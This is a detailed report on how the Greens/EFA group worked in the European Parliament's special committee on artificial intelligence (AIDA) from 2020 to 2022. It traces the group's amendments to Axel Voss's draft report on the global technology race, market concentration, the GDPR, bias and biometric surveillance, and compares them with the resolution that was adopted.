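# The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament's special committee on artificial intelligence (AIDA), 2020–2022

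## What was the AIDA committee, and who represented the Greens/EFA in it?

The Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA) was a temporary committee of the European Parliament that studied artificial intelligence from September 2020 to March 2022. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian member of the liberal group Renew Europe, chaired it. Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), was its rapporteur, the member who drafts a committee's report and leads the negotiations on it. The Parliament adopted the report as a resolution on 3 May 2022.

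Members of the Parliament sit in political groups rather than by country. The Greens/EFA group combines the Greens, the regionalist parties of the European Free Alliance and a few allied members. It often appears in the Parliament's records under its French abbreviation, Verts/ALE. The group objected to much of Voss's first draft and proposed changes, many of them together with the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D), then voted for the revised report.

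### Mandate and powers

Most of the Parliament's work on legislation takes place in standing committees, which are permanent and have a fixed field such as industry or civil liberties. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law, one or more of these committees prepare the Parliament's position on it. The Parliament creates a special committee for a single subject and a limited time. Under the European Parliament's *Decision on setting up a special committee on artificial intelligence*, AIDA had 33 members, a term of 12 months and three things to study:

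- the future impact of AI on the EU economy, in fields from skills and employment to health, transport, defence and e-government
- the challenges of deploying AI, and what it contributes to business value and economic growth
- the strategies of countries outside the EU.

At the end of its work, the committee had to give the standing committees an evaluation setting out common EU objectives for the medium and long term, and a roadmap for reaching them. The committee started from four Commission papers from February 2020, including a data strategy and a White Paper on AI.

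The three tasks are largely economic, and the third lends itself to comparison with other powers, so a draft about Europe's place in a technology race was within the mandate, whatever its critics thought of it. The committee's programme was broader. The resolution that the European Parliament (2022) adopted contains six case studies, on health, the Green Deal (the EU's climate programme), external policy and security, competitiveness, the labour market, and the future of democracy.

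AIDA had no legislative power. *Imminent negotiations in European Parliament on creation of special 'artificial intelligence' committee* (Petitjean and Hansens, February 2020) reported that the planned committee could at most adopt a non-legislative own-initiative report, which the Parliament writes without a proposal from the Commission. The resolution that follows such a report states the Parliament's position and may call on the Commission or the member states to act, but they are not legally required to.

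In April 2021, seven months after AIDA's first meeting, the Commission proposed a binding law, the AI Act. The Parliament negotiated it separately from AIDA's report, though some of the same people worked on both. Tudorache was co-rapporteur on the Act for the civil liberties committee, and Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of AIDA, was co-rapporteur for the internal market committee. Bertuzzi (2022) reported in *EU lawmakers adopt recommendations on Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the news site Euractiv, that several parliamentary officials warned against exaggerating the connection between the report and the Act. In their view, an own-initiative report could only send a political message, and negotiations on the Act would be much tougher. A colleague nevertheless accused Voss of trying to link the two.

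### How the Parliament set up the committee

AIDA came out of a bargain among the Parliament's three largest groups, the EPP, the S&D and Renew. Klaus Welle, the Parliament's Secretary-General, and Antonio Tajani, its former President, had promoted the idea of special committees on major current issues. The three groups then divided the leading posts, with the EPP having first claim on the cancer committee, the S&D on the disinformation committee, and Renew on the artificial intelligence committee.

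The Greens/EFA opposed this plan. The group feared that the new committees would reduce the powers of the standing committees, according to *MEPs are struggling to agree on creation of special committees*, a February 2020 report by the Brussels news service Agence Europe. Some members of the three largest groups shared this fear. The objection concerned special committees in general, not AI. The draft mandate partly addressed it, since AIDA was not to encroach on the work of standing committees such as Legal Affairs, Industry and Consumer Protection.

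The larger groups had a separate dispute over the committee's scope. The S&D wanted it to deal only with artificial intelligence, while Renew wanted a broader mandate for digital affairs. Petitjean and Fontana, in *Artificial intelligence paralyses discussions on European Parliament special committees*, linked the dispute to the many own-initiative reports on digital policy that various groups were already working on. Agence Europe reported that on 11 June 2020 the Conference of Presidents, in which the group leaders meet, agreed to set up the committee without extending it to digital business. Renew still kept the committee's chair.

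The full Parliament voted later in June and passed the decision by 574 votes to 41, with 72 abstentions. The Greens/EFA had tabled ten of the fifteen amendments, and Parliament rejected all of them. Five concerned the recitals, which state the reasons for the decision. The other five concerned the paragraphs that follow, and two of those would have deleted a paragraph. The best supported of the ten, to paragraph 3, received 243 votes to 436, so it must have had support from well outside the group. The least supported received 70 to 610. Neither the voting record nor Parltrack, a website that collects the Parliament's records, gives the amendments' wording, so the group's fear for the standing committees is the only clear part of its position in 2020.

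Each group gets seats on a special committee according to its size in the chamber (Science|Business, *European Parliament names MEPs on artificial intelligence, cancer plan and foreign interference*, 2020). In July 2021, Parliament raised AIDA's membership to 34 (European Parliament, 2021). The Greens/EFA held none of the committee's offices. Members elected Tudorache as chair by acclamation, and two vice-chairs came from the S&D and two from the EPP (European Parliament, *New committee on Artificial Intelligence begins its work*).

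The group was also small, casting three of the 33 votes in AIDA's final vote. The Greens/EFA, the S&D and The Left together had 11 votes that day, or 16 with Renew, still just under half. A change to Voss's text that the EPP resisted would have needed nearly everyone else's agreement, so the Greens/EFA had to rely mainly on negotiation.

### From draft to resolution

The rapporteur writes the first draft of an own-initiative report. Voss's text, the European Parliament's *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2021), is 37 pages long. Nearly all of it is a motion for a resolution, which is the text the Parliament will vote on, and it ends with a short explanatory statement.

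Members then table amendments, alone, with colleagues or for their whole group. Each amendment names the recital or paragraph it would change and shows the new wording beside the old. The amendments to Voss's draft fill five documents and are numbered up to at least 827. Damian Boeselager tabled Amendment 827, which concerns paragraph 104, "on behalf of the Greens/EFA Group" (European Parliament, 2022).

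Voting separately on hundreds of competing amendments would be unlikely to produce a coherent text, so the rapporteur negotiates with the shadow rapporteurs, the members who follow the report for the other groups. They try to agree on a single wording, called a compromise amendment, to replace the amendments that deal with the same passage. If the committee adopts the compromise, the amendments it covers lapse without a vote.

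According to the minutes of the AIDA committee's last meeting, the European Parliament's *Procès-verbal de la réunion du mardi 22 mars 2022* (2022), members adopted every compromise amendment to the committee's report in the morning, and all the amendments that these covered lapsed. In the afternoon they voted on the text as a whole, and all three Greens/EFA votes were in favour. The report then went to the full Parliament, which adopted it as a resolution.

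The procedure makes it harder to tell how much each group influenced the final text. A Greens/EFA amendment that lapsed had not been rejected, and some or all of its substance may have gone into the compromise. Compromises also do not show which group supplied a given phrase. The best available method is to compare the draft, the amendment and the adopted text, but a match between the amendment and the adopted text may be partly due to other groups that had asked for the same thing.

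### Timeline

- June 2020: The Parliament decided to set up AIDA.
- 10 July 2020: The Parliament's President announced that the groups had named their members, as the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2020) record.
- 23 September 2020: The committee met for the first time.
- 27 January 2021: Pascal Canfin, chair of the committee on the environment and public health, joined Tudorache in opening a morning of discussion, according to the European Parliament's *Procès-verbal Réunion du 27 janvier 2021* (2021).
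- 1 and 4 March 2021: AIDA held joint hearings on external policy and defence.
- 9 March 2021: The Parliament announced that there were no objections to extending AIDA's term by six months, Agence Europe (2021) reported. This gave the committee 18 months in all.
- April 2021: The Commission proposed the AI Act.
- 14 June 2021: AIDA and the agriculture committee held a hearing on farming and food security. A working paper followed, the European Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on 'AI, Agriculture and Food Security'* (2021), with the main points from the two panels of experts.
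- 30 September 2021: The committee held a hearing on AI and the EU's data strategy.
- 2 November 2021: Voss's draft bears this date. He presented it to the committee a week later, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence development, draft 'Voss' report presented to European Parliament*.
- 30 November 2021: The committee held a hearing on AI and bias.
- 16 December 2021: The deadline for amendments expired at noon.
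- 13 January 2022: The committee debated the amendments. A notice on IEU Monitoring, a website that carries announcements from the EU institutions, already gave 22 March as the date of the committee vote.
- 10 February 2022: The committee debated the state of the negotiations.
- 22 March 2022: The committee adopted the report.
- 23 March 2022: AIDA's mandate ended.
- 5 April 2022: The committee's text, the European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (2022), went to the plenary.
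- 3 May 2022: The plenary adopted the resolution, as the summary of the European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* records.

Members had a little over six weeks from the date of the draft to submit amendments, and then about three months to agree on compromises. Mangin reported in *Artificial intelligence, last sticking points of Axel Voss' report debated* that by 10 February the negotiators had completed only the first chapter and some points of the second, such as AI in medicine. They still had to discuss the Green Deal, job security and parts of the material on democracy.

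Voss complained that the same issues kept causing disagreement. He listed data protection and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, the EU's law on personal data), whether to mention China by name, geopolitical challenges, and AI-generated data. Andrus Ansip, a Renew member from Estonia, wanted the report to stay away from law enforcement, which the Parliament would have to debate separately. The committee had less than six weeks left, and no further extension was expected.

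### The Greens/EFA members

Damian Boeselager is the member named most often in connection with the report. He is a German member of Volt, a party that campaigns across Europe, so he sat in the group without belonging to a Green party. Greens/EFA's *Damian Boeselager* (2023), his page on the group's website, lists him as a substitute member of AIDA. Substitutes may speak in committee but vote only in place of an absent full member, as Boeselager must have done on 22 March 2022.

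He was probably the group's shadow rapporteur. He tabled amendments in the group's name, and when the committee adopted the report he told Euractiv what "we" had managed to get into it, which suggests he had helped negotiate it. But neither his page on the group's website nor the minutes of the final meeting give him that title. Renew, by contrast, called Ansip its shadow rapporteur in a statement on IEU Monitoring.

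Alexandra Geese, a German Green, and Kim van Sparrentak, of the Dutch party GroenLinks, were full members of the committee. Sergey Lagodinsky, another German Green, was a substitute like Boeselager and took part in some of the hearings.

All four spoke there. The European Parliament's *Procès-verbal Audition commune sur la dimension politique extérieure de l'IA* (2021) records that Lagodinsky spoke on 1 March 2021 in the session on diplomacy and global governance. Geese spoke on 4 March in the session on cybersecurity and defence, where the experts included NATO's deputy secretary general and an adviser from the non-governmental organisation Article 36.

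Boeselager was the main Greens/EFA speaker at the data strategy hearing. The European Parliament's *Procès-verbal Réunion du 30 septembre 2021* (2021) lists him twice, first in an exchange with Kilian Gross, a Commission official responsible for AI policy, and then in a panel with speakers from Microsoft, the Eticas Foundation, New York University's GovLab and the Open Knowledge Foundation. Lagodinsky spoke in the second panel, which included Sarah Chander of the digital rights network EDRi.

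Geese and van Sparrentak both spoke at the hearing on bias (European Parliament, *Procès-verbal Réunion du 30 novembre 2021*, 2021). Geese was on the panel with Timnit Gebru, a researcher on AI ethics, and Michael O'Flaherty, the director of the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, while van Sparrentak was on the panel on algorithmic accountability and data governance. The hearing took place four weeks after the date of Voss's draft, but members still had two weeks to table amendments.

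The minutes list names and topics but not what anyone said. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Damian Boeselager insists on need to fight against discrimination* adds a little about the debate of 13 January 2022, in which the groups differed over how the future AI law should fit with the GDPR. Voss asked the committee to pay particular attention to data.

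## Why did the Greens/EFA reject the draft's story of a technology race?

In the first eight paragraphs of his draft, Voss described a global technology race that Europe was losing. The Greens/EFA tabled rewrites of seven of them and proposed deleting paragraph 6. The group agreed that Europe invested too little in AI, but it thought the main danger came from a few firms dominating digital markets, wherever those firms were based.

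Bertuzzi reported that progressive groups in general criticised the draft's narrative as too focused on international competition. Two Socialists, Brando Benifei of Italy and Miapetra Kumpula-Natri of Finland, signed eight of the fourteen amendments that the Greens/EFA tabled to the introduction. The Greens/EFA attached no written reasons to any of the fourteen, so the best evidence of the group's thinking is the wording it proposed in place of Voss's.

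### Voss's argument

The European Parliament's draft report begins with the claim that the world is on the verge of a fourth industrial revolution, driven by data and algorithms as the first three were by steam, electricity and computers. According to Voss, this revolution had set off a "global tech race" in which digital sovereignty was a condition of great-power status, and power might shift away from the Western world. He argued that Europe had set international standards for centuries but had fallen behind in a "winner-takes-most" economy, and that it might see its values replaced, its companies marginalised and its living standards drastically reduced.

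He then described two threats. The first was that authoritarian states were using digital tools for manipulation, espionage and disinformation, which he called an existential threat to democratic societies. The second was that the EU was failing to turn its inventions into products, so foreign corporations took its best ideas, talent and companies. As evidence, he noted that only eight of the top 200 digital companies were based in the EU. He added that Europe's high wages and generous welfare systems depended on competing with the rest of the world.

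Paragraph 6 concluded that the race had become "a fight for survival for the EU", and that the EU would end up as "a digital colony of China, the US and other states" unless it acted swiftly and courageously.

Voss was much calmer about AI itself. In paragraph 8 he described it as an efficient tool without magical powers, and most developments in AI as positive. A few paragraphs later he treated superintelligence as speculation and the vast majority of existing systems as almost or completely free of risk. In paragraph 15 he wrote that public debate should "therefore" focus more on AI's enormous potential, from fighting climate change, pandemics and starvation to personalised medicine and fitness programmes.

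He had serious arguments for his view of Europe's position. Agence Europe reported that when he presented the draft, he pointed to the investments China and the US had already made in AI. In the draft he also called current funding "a drop in the ocean" and said the EU had no AI centre comparable with Silicon Valley, Boston, Toronto, Tel Aviv or Seoul. Eight companies out of 200 is 4 per cent, a very small share for an economy of the EU's size. The Greens/EFA did not dispute the figure and repeated it in their own version of paragraph 3.

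But figures like these show commercial weakness, which falls far short of a fight for survival. Voss also wrote, without giving a source, that European economic growth was "constantly declining". Four Renew members, including Tudorache, wanted to delete that claim.

### The first four paragraphs

In the European Parliament's *Amendements 1* (2021), the French version of the first volume of amendments, a group of Socialists headed by Benifei proposed deleting paragraphs 2 to 6. Two of them, Benifei and Kumpula-Natri, also signed the Greens/EFA's replacements for paragraphs 2, 3 and 5. Perhaps they wanted something to fall back on if the other groups would not accept a deletion.

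Amendment 40, which the two Socialists also signed, replaced paragraph 1. It left out the four industrial revolutions and stated that digital technologies were transforming economies, societies and international relations at great speed. AI could bring large benefits when people used it for the common good, and the digital transition had to respect fundamental rights and serve humanity. The same members proposed two new paragraphs to follow it:

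- Amendment 41 listed the industries that had grown up around digital technology, such as search, cloud computing, online advertising and social networks, and noted that they were now among the largest businesses in the world.
- Amendment 42 set the benefits of AI, such as new products, more choice for consumers and more efficient production, against the risk that it would reduce human agency. It added that so radical a change would affect people differently depending on where they lived and on their social and economic situation.

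The European Parliament's final report kept Voss's references to industrial revolutions, but its paragraph 1 also contains the demand that digital technologies "serve humanity", as in Amendment 40, and the sentence on unequal effects from Amendment 42. The rest of Amendment 42 appears almost complete in paragraph 7. The Greens/EFA had tabled that passage again on its own, as Amendment 91, to replace Voss's paragraph 7, which compared the data layer that AI controls to a fifth element after air, earth, water and fire. Members of nearly every group, including Voss himself, asked to remove the comparison, and the negotiators did so. They also corrected his estimate of AI's contribution to the world economy by 2030 from EUR 11 billion to EUR 11 trillion. The adopted introduction has no list of digital industries like the one in Amendment 41.

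Paragraph 2 of the draft introduced the race. In Amendment 47, the Greens/EFA and the two Socialists acknowledged that AI had a geopolitical side, but attributed it to the economic value and technical capability that build up in the economies spending the most on AI. They noted that digital sovereignty had become a political aim in many countries, but did not call it a condition of great-power status.

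The adopted text includes this explanation nearly word for word, as far as one can tell across two languages, and the "global tech race" became a "global competition". Other parts of the new paragraph match requests from other groups. Renew members had wanted to replace "sovereignty" with "competitiveness", and The Left had wanted to mention strategic autonomy; the final version includes both terms. It also replaces Voss's power shift away from the West with the more neutral idea that new technologies could affect "the geopolitical power status of entire countries".

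The Socialists and The Left each proposed deleting paragraph 3. The joint Amendment 55 was milder. It kept Voss's line about Europe's centuries of technological leadership, then stated that Europe now invested clearly less in AI than the US or China but remained competitive in research. The point about research was a useful correction, since Voss's introduction did not mention that Europe was doing well at any stage of AI development.

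Parliament added both points but kept Voss's statement that Europe "has therefore fallen behind". It removed the reference to a "winner-takes-most" economy and the one to a drastic fall in living standards, which Renew had also wanted to remove. It also changed the wording about European values from "being globally replaced" to "being challenged".

The Greens/EFA tabled Amendment 62, their version of paragraph 4, without the Socialists. The group accepted that authoritarian states used digital tools for manipulation, and that espionage and disinformation threatened democratic societies, but it removed the word "existential". It also widened the warning to cover abuse by public authorities in general, especially in autocratic and totalitarian regimes, and wanted people to be able to protect themselves from dubious data collection in everyday life.

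The adopted paragraph no longer mentions the existential threat, saying instead that espionage, sabotage and disinformation "challenge democratic societies". It also omits the clause on data collection. The largest change is that it now names "some corporate actors" alongside autocratic governments, which corresponds to an amendment by Eva Kaili and four other Socialists. The mention of sabotage came from Voss and his EPP colleagues.

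### Market power or nationality?

The Greens/EFA's main disagreement with Voss is clearest in three amendments to the economic part of the introduction, all of which Benifei and Kumpula-Natri signed.

Amendment 56 dealt with the role of nationality. Many governments were spending heavily to promote AI, but the people and companies behind the technology did not divide neatly along national borders. Most technology firms had customers, shareholders, employees and suppliers in many countries. The costs of an oligopoly, a market that a few sellers control, therefore depended on the structure of the market in which the abuse took place, not on where the dominant firms had their headquarters.

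Amendment 74, a replacement for paragraph 5, explained that many digital markets had become highly concentrated because digital businesses can grow quickly and often benefit from network effects, meaning that a service becomes more useful as more people join it. In these markets, a few platforms, most of them American at the time, could lead in bringing new technology to market, attract the best ideas and talent, and make extraordinary profits.

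According to Amendment 77, legislation was partly to blame because the EU had lacked adequate tools to ensure fair competition in the digital economy. Firms that dominated the data economy might also come to dominate the AI economy. The amendment called on the Commission and the member states to keep strengthening the rules and to put considerable resources into applying them.

Voss and the Greens/EFA could thus draw different conclusions from the same eight European companies. Europe needs more large technology firms of its own if the problem is that it is losing a race. But if the problem is concentration, a European search engine with 90 per cent of the market would be no better for its customers and would-be competitors than an American one.

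The argument is strong on prices, choice and the chances of new firms, but weaker as a reply to some of Voss's other concerns. Well-paid jobs tend to be near a company's headquarters, and a foreign government may have more influence over a firm based on its territory. The Left made a similar point in its amendments. It cited the spying by supposedly like-minded partners that Edward Snowden had revealed, and it wanted the EU to depend less on China, the US and other states for AI. The Greens/EFA also paid some attention to nationality. They compared Europe's investment with that of the US and China, and counted how many leading firms were European.

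Voss had also addressed market power. In paragraph 51, in the chapter on competitiveness, he wrote that companies adopting AI might pull so far ahead of others that a "two-tier economy" with many bankruptcies could result. In paragraph 52, which was very similar to Amendment 77, he wrote that the largest technology companies would probably dominate AI too and could again become gatekeepers to markets and customers. He argued that because they already collected most of the data that AI depends on, their dominance could "become a driver of further market dominance". In paragraph 53 he added that promising European AI projects often grew too slowly, or that large technology companies bought them when they did succeed.

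The idea that dominance in data could carry over into AI was already in the draft when the Greens/EFA proposed it, but they gave it more weight. Voss raised it some 45 paragraphs after the "fight for survival", as one of several difficulties for European industry. The Greens/EFA and the two Socialists wanted it in the introduction to explain why Europe had fallen behind, and they added that better competition law could have helped to prevent it.

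The Greens/EFA got much of what they wanted. Paragraph 5 of the adopted text begins with scalability and network effects and follows Amendment 74 closely, including its reference to the extraordinary profits of a few mostly American platforms. It then repeats Amendment 77's warning that firms with a dominant share of the data business will probably come to dominate AI too. The paragraph keeps Voss's count of eight companies among 200, next to a call from Renew to complete the digital single market, but omits his sentences on declining growth and on wages and welfare.

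The adopted introduction omits the more contentious parts of the group's case, namely the argument that a firm's home country is irrelevant to the harm an oligopoly does and the criticism of earlier competition law. The negotiators accepted the group's account of how digital markets work, but they did not agree on who was to blame.

When the committee adopted the report in March 2022, Damian Boeselager told Bertuzzi that "we" had obtained strong language on access to the AI economy for researchers, start-ups and small and medium-sized firms, "including to the data that trains it". He said today's concentration in the data economy must not extend into AI. Access to data is a practical answer to the problem in Amendment 77, since a new firm can hardly compete with a large platform if only the platform has the data needed to train a system.

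### How "digital colony" disappeared

In Amendment 79, the Greens/EFA proposed deleting paragraph 6 without replacing it. Members tabled eight amendments to the paragraph in all.

| Amendment | Tabled by | "Fight for survival" | "Digital colony" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | Nine Socialists | Deleted | Deleted |
| 79 | Greens/EFA | Deleted | Deleted |
| 80 | The Left | Deleted | Replaced by a call to limit dependence on other states |
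| 81 | Tudorache and two others (Renew) | Kept | Deleted |
| 82 | Ansip, Tudorache and six others (Renew) | Kept | Replaced by a warning about having to follow others' rules and standards |
| 83 | Two members of The Left | Deleted | Replaced by a call for strategic autonomy |
| 84 | Voss and 14 others (EPP) | Kept | Replaced by a warning that the EU would be at the mercy of other states |
| 85 | Sabrina Pignedoli, an Italian member | Replaced by "a priority" | Kept |

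Seven of the eight amendments, including one from Voss himself, would have removed "digital colony". Almost nobody was defending the phrase by December 2021, so its removal was hardly a victory for the Greens/EFA in particular. Opinion was more divided on the "fight for survival". The EPP and Renew amendments kept it, while the Socialists, the Greens/EFA, The Left and Pignedoli wanted to remove it.

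The adopted text contains neither phrase. It describes technological leadership as "a priority in the EU", as Pignedoli had suggested. It also states that if the EU does not act "swiftly and courageously", it will have to follow "rules and standards set by others", which matches the second Renew amendment. The paragraph no longer names China or the US. The Greens/EFA did not get the deletion they had asked for, and the paragraph still contains a calmer version of Voss's warning, with possible damage to political stability, social security and individual liberties.

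### The promise of AI, and those who might lose by it

In paragraph 8 of the draft, Voss described a race for AI leadership within the wider technology race. The Greens/EFA's Amendment 108 deleted the reference to a race, along with the claim that most developments in AI were positive. It described the economic value AI could bring to those able to produce it profitably or adopt it effectively, and to the countries where they did so. The group kept Voss's view that AI was a tool without magical powers and did not require the law to be completely rewritten.

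The adopted paragraph refers to a "global contest for AI leadership", which is similar to a race, and then uses the Greens/EFA's description of economic value. Much of the rest matches amendments from outside the group. The EPP asked to call AI a set of tools and techniques, Renew observed that technologies depend on how people design them, and Socialist members warned of risks to individuals and society. Geert Bourgeois, a Flemish member, stressed that the EU should be able to define its own approach to regulation.

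The group also proposed two new paragraphs about harms AI might cause. Amendment 115 concerned people who could not learn new skills fast enough and might lose their jobs or their place in society. The group argued that retraining would help only some of them, so governments also had to consider social security, urban and rural infrastructure, and democratic processes. In Amendment 121, the group listed rights at risk, including equality before the law, privacy and freedom of expression, and warned that the rapid growth of AI could undermine the EU's climate targets.

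Both amendments clearly influenced the adopted text. Paragraph 10 covers the same subject as Amendment 115 in milder terms, without the references to job losses and exclusion. Paragraph 11 includes several of the rights from Amendment 121 and also covers the small share of women among AI professionals, which Socialist members had raised.

Voss's paragraph 15 changed considerably when it became paragraph 18. The new version drops the claim that AI offers humankind a "unique chance" to improve almost every area of life. It encourages a debate on how to explore AI's "enormous potential" on the basis of European values and principles such as transparency, fairness and accountability, and describes AI as an "auxiliary tool" that should extend people's abilities without limiting their freedom to act and decide. In paragraph 16, Parliament also acknowledged that some AI systems had already caused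 racial and sex discrimination. Voss's draft had gone straight from hypothetical fears and mostly harmless systems to the call for more attention to AI's potential.

The official accounts of the report stayed closer to the draft's story of a technology race. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial intelligence*, an announcement of the committee's vote, says that public debate "should focus on" the technology's enormous potential to complement humans and that the EU has fallen behind in a "global race". The European Parliament's summary of the resolution also describes the EU as lagging behind China and the US, and warns of a risk that undemocratic actors will often set future standards.

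## What did the Greens/EFA want changed on regulation and data protection?

The Greens/EFA wanted to keep the GDPR and enforce it better, while Voss wanted to revise some of its main principles. The group tried to delete most of his arguments for regulating AI lightly. The two sides were closer on innovation, and their amendments on regulatory sandboxes, where developers test systems under supervision and relaxed rules, were nearly identical. In the end, Voss lost his calls for GDPR reform and for police use of facial recognition, but he kept text on the risk-based approach, sandboxes and law enforcement.

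### How deregulatory was the draft?

In paragraphs 13 and 14 of the European Parliament's draft, Voss described superintelligence as speculative and gave harmless examples of existing AI, such as automatic translation, gaming machines and factory robots. He concluded that only a very small number of uses were risky and that only those required regulatory action.

The argument does not support so strong a conclusion, because doubts about superintelligence have no bearing on the risks of existing systems, and a few harmless examples do not show how common the harmful ones are.

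In paragraph 108, Voss applied the same view to legislation. He wanted lawmakers to regulate particular uses of AI according to their risk, and companies to regulate themselves where the risk was low. The Commission had also taken a risk-based approach in its proposal for the AI Act, but Voss wanted to limit the burden on companies in several ways:

- New ethical guidelines should not be stricter than the existing rules for human or automated actions (paragraph 111).
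- Small firms and start-ups would benefit from an exemption for dealings between businesses (paragraph 110).
- Developers could assess the risks of their own systems before selling them, as long as authorities monitored the market and enforced the rules for high-risk systems afterwards (paragraph 117).

Voss's draft was fairly demanding for a small group of high-risk systems and very light for the rest. Developers of high-risk systems would have to keep secure logs and build in "kill switches" so that people could stop the systems immediately. Operators of these systems would need insurance and would be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they were not at fault. Voss also thought the EU could gain an advantage by regulating AI before other powers did.

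In the European Parliament's *Amendments 826* (2021), the Greens/EFA proposed deleting paragraphs 108 and 117, as well as paragraph 109, which set out criteria for deciding what counted as high-risk. Nine Socialists proposed the same three deletions. The Greens/EFA's amendment to paragraph 110 replaced the exemption for dealings between businesses with a warning that smaller firms might need legal protection from dominant ones. The group agreed with Voss that complex rules could put small firms at a disadvantage, since large companies can afford big legal departments.

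Some of the group's changes would have removed safeguards. It proposed deleting the paragraph on logs and kill switches and removing strict liability and compulsory insurance from paragraph 121. The same nine Socialists wanted to delete both paragraphs, and wrote in another amendment that they looked forward to a Commission proposal on AI liability. The Greens/EFA may also have preferred to leave such details to binding laws, but they gave no reasons.

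The adopted text keeps the risk-based approach.

### Should the EU revise the GDPR?

Voss described data protection as an obstacle in several parts of the draft. In paragraph 25, he wrote that the GDPR's limits on how long and for what purposes organisations may use data, and member states' differing interpretations, had caused legal uncertainty in the health sector. He also wrote that rules on specific consent delayed scientific discoveries by making medical data harder to reuse. In paragraph 59, he wrote that national authorities gave AI developers conflicting interpretations and too little guidance on datasets that mix personal and other data. He also described autonomous AI systems as "at odds" with some of the GDPR's principles.

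Authorities could solve part of this problem by agreeing on how to interpret the law, but some of Voss's complaints were about the law itself. Under the principle of purpose limitation, an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose may not freely use it for another. Under data minimisation, it may collect only the data it needs. Voss was right that these principles can hinder developers who want to train AI on large amounts of existing data.

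The official draft did not explicitly call for a revision of the GDPR. Voss wrote in its final pages that a character limit had made him leave out many recommendations, and that he would table the missing paragraphs as amendments. A version of the draft on his website, dated 9 November 2021, was 18 pages longer and more openly deregulatory. In it, Voss asked the EU institutions to reduce the number of new laws "drastically" and proposed "as much as necessary, as little as possible" as a guiding principle for regulators.

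The longer version also called for a "limited revision" of the GDPR to replace or reinterpret purpose limitation, data minimisation, informed consent and other concepts. Voss and eleven EPP colleagues tabled this passage as Amendment 973. They proposed replacing data minimisation with "data sovereignty", which would let users make their own decisions about their data. In Amendment 974, they wanted the law to state that data protection was not an absolute right and had to be balanced against other rights, such as the freedom to conduct a business.

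Although the revision was described as limited, it would have affected some of the GDPR's most basic rules. Data sovereignty would probably also protect people less well than data minimisation, which restricts a company even when its customers would agree to hand over more data. Under data sovereignty, customers would have to protect themselves through their own choices.

The Greens/EFA proposed better enforcement instead. Their amendments often dealt with the same practical problems as those from the EPP:

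| Subject | Voss and EPP colleagues | Greens/EFA |
|---|---|---|
| Differing national interpretations | Make the procedure for coordinating national authorities compulsory and leave less room for national rules (974) | Use the existing procedure quickly and effectively, and give authorities more technical expertise (970) |
| Anonymous data | Create a clear legal basis, with guidelines and a checklist (969) | Ask the European Data Protection Board for guidelines and a checklist (965) |
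| Data from connected devices | Clarify the rights of developers and companies that help to create the data (966) | Give users full rights to the non-personal data from devices they control (956) |
| Data that companies hold | Encourage voluntary sharing with subsidies or tax breaks (953) | Require companies to provide technical access in certain cases (961) |

The two sides agreed that the existing guidance on anonymous data was not practical enough, and that AI could sometimes identify people in supposedly anonymous datasets. The Greens/EFA added that once someone has been identified, the GDPR applies in full again and using the data without a legal basis is illegal. Both sides also asked for more research on ways to train AI without exposing personal data. The group therefore accepted that developers needed more data and clearer rules, but it wanted to meet those needs within the GDPR.

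The groups still disagreed about the GDPR when AIDA debated the amendments on 13 January 2022. The adopted text does not include Voss's calls for GDPR reform. Their omission was the Greens/EFA's clearest success on data protection, although the amendments do not show how much the group contributed to it.

### Bias and discrimination

In paragraph 68, Voss linked data protection to discrimination, writing that AI systems often become biased because their training data includes too few people from groups that face discrimination. He added that developers might also have too little data overall, which could result from "overly strict data protection provisions".

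This is possible, since a system trained on very few people from a minority may work badly for that minority, and privacy rules may make it harder to collect more examples. But Voss gave no case of this happening. He also weakened the argument in his next paragraph, where he doubted whether more diverse data could remove certain biases, because algorithms learn to be as discriminatory as the society they observe. If a company has favoured men for decades, for example, a larger set of its hiring records will contain more of the same discrimination.

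In paragraph 114, Voss called attempts to remove all bias from algorithms "frequently misguided", since no dataset is free of bias, and he wanted to revisit the requirement that training data be "complete and free of errors". In Amendment 900, the Greens/EFA deleted only the sentence on revisiting that requirement, and kept both his statement about misguided attempts and his call to work with developers against structural bias. The group thus accepted that perfect neutrality was impossible, but did not think this justified lower standards for data.

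Andrus Ansip and six Renew colleagues wanted the requirement to be an objective that would not make developers liable. Seven Socialists asked for a balanced requirement and pointed to the wording of the proposed AI Act. Another Socialist amendment and one from The Left would have deleted the whole paragraph.

According to Agence Europe, Damian Boeselager stressed the fight against discrimination in the January debate, while Voss stressed data. These concerns overlap, since poor data can cause discrimination. But a legislator worried mainly about a lack of data will want to make it easier to collect, while one worried mainly about discrimination will also want rules on how companies and authorities use the resulting systems.

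### Bans and biometric data

Voss argued in paragraph 61 that many policymakers called for bans on certain AI technologies without analysing whether these were necessary and proportionate. He warned that such bans could lead to overregulation, harm European companies and even make people less safe. In paragraph 62, he described the use of AI to collect biometric data, such as fingerprints, voices and faces, as potentially "highly appropriate and beneficial". His examples included searching databases of criminal suspects, identifying victims of human trafficking, keeping children away from pornography, and preventing illegal parking and welfare fraud.

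It is reasonable to ask for an analysis before a ban, but these examples have little in common. Checking a film viewer's age affects one person at one moment, while a camera network that compares every passer-by with a police database affects everyone in the area, most of whom are not suspected of anything. The benefits of age checks are not an argument for the camera network. Identifying trafficking victims is also a much more serious purpose than catching people who park illegally.

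Voss did recognise some of the dangers in paragraph 63, where he wrote that the same technologies raised crucial ethical and legal questions and that there had already been serious wrongdoing in the EU. He criticised member states for relying on the police and on poorly supervised private companies to collect data, and noted that such companies regularly sold highly sensitive data to others.

The European Parliament's *Amendments 556* (2021), the French version of another volume, contains both sides' proposed changes to this paragraph. Voss had written that AI could raise these questions. In Amendment 560, the Greens/EFA stated "with concern" that it did. They kept his criticism of data collection and added a reference to the right to data protection. In Amendment 559, Voss and his EPP colleagues withdrew the criticism of the member states, which the Greens/EFA wanted to keep. They wrote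 instead that independent bodies reviewed data collection by the states, but often did not review collection by private companies.

Voss's most specific proposal on biometrics, in paragraph 151, was for the police to use real-time facial recognition "in select locations" to prevent and investigate serious crimes. He also claimed that carefully developed algorithms could be more neutral than human officers, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement that no algorithm is completely impartial.

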